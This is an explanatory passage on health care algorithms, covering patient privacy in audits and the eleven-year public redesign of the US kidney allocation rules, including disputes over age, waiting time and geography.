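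Privacy is a more serious obstacle for researchers, who need each patient's score along with their illnesses. Removing names does not always protect people, since a rare disease and a postal code may identify someone. Publishing only group averages is safer, and Medicare usually hides any figure based on ten or fewer people. In the worked audit, that practice would hide the small hospital's results for its ten patients from group B, and so conceal the groups we know least about. Pooling records in a secure database for approved researchers avoids much of this. Another option is a synthetic dataset, which imitates the patterns in real records without containing any real patient. The researchers who compared cost models with more and fewer inputs used one, so they didn't need anyone's medical records.

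### Eleven years to change the kidney rules

The US kidney allocation system is the best-documented case of a health care algorithm that the public helped to write. David Robinson's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (Stanford HAI, 2020) describes its history, drawing on policy documents and interviews with ten experts. Under the old rules, a kidney from a young donor could go to an old patient with few years left, while a young patient got an old kidney that would soon fail. The United Network for Organ Sharing began redesigning the system in 2003.

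Its early work focused on life-years from transplant, the extra years a patient would gain from a kidney compared with staying on dialysis. A 2008 proposal to maximize this number would have favored younger patients across the board. The next plan would have given the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest to the patients expected to live longest, and the other 80% to people within 15 years of the donor's age.

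Older patients would have done better under this plan than under the first. But the federal government objected that using age so directly in a federally funded program violated the Age Discrimination Act. Public comments supported the objection. One patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, argued that the plan punished people who had looked after themselves. Healthy habits had delayed this patient's kidney failure, and the plan would have placed the patient lower on the list as a result.

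The network dropped age matching for most kidneys. Under the system that started in December 2014, the best fifth go first to the candidates with the longest predicted survival, and waiting time counts for much more in the rest. Age is still one of the four facts in the survival score and weighs heavily, so the public process limited its role to a minority of kidneys and made it less explicit. It's hard to say how much the comments contributed. Robinson concludes that public input improved agreement on the result but that legal and political authorities set its bounds. In this case the legal objection probably counted for more than the comments.

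The process met Daniels and Sabin's conditions far better than the one behind the UK liver score did. The network published its proposals and the reasons for them, patients could object before the rule applied to them, and a federal agency with legal power made the network take one objection seriously.

The process also took eleven years. The network's simulations forecast that the new system would add more than 8,000 years of life annually from the same supply of kidneys. If that was right, finishing in six years would have gained about 40,000 years of life over the following five. This is a rough upper figure, since it relies on a simulation and assumes that a quicker process would have reached the same rule.

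The long argument about age harmed Black patients, among others, by delaying a change in how the network counted waiting time. The 2014 system began to count it from the start of dialysis instead of from the day a transplant center put the patient on its list. Black patients tended to reach the list later in their illness, so the old method had denied them years of credit, and their transplant rate rose after the change. The change did not depend on the argument about age, so in principle the network could have made it years earlier.

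Robinson also notes that the public debate focused mostly on equity, and few people examined a large problem with geography. The network offered organs first within local donation areas whose boundaries were largely arbitrary, and waits could be up to 20 times longer in one area than in another. Wealthy patients could join lists in several areas and travel. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the river in New Jersey would have gone first to a less sick patient there. Within days, the network replaced the lung boundaries with a circle around each donor hospital.
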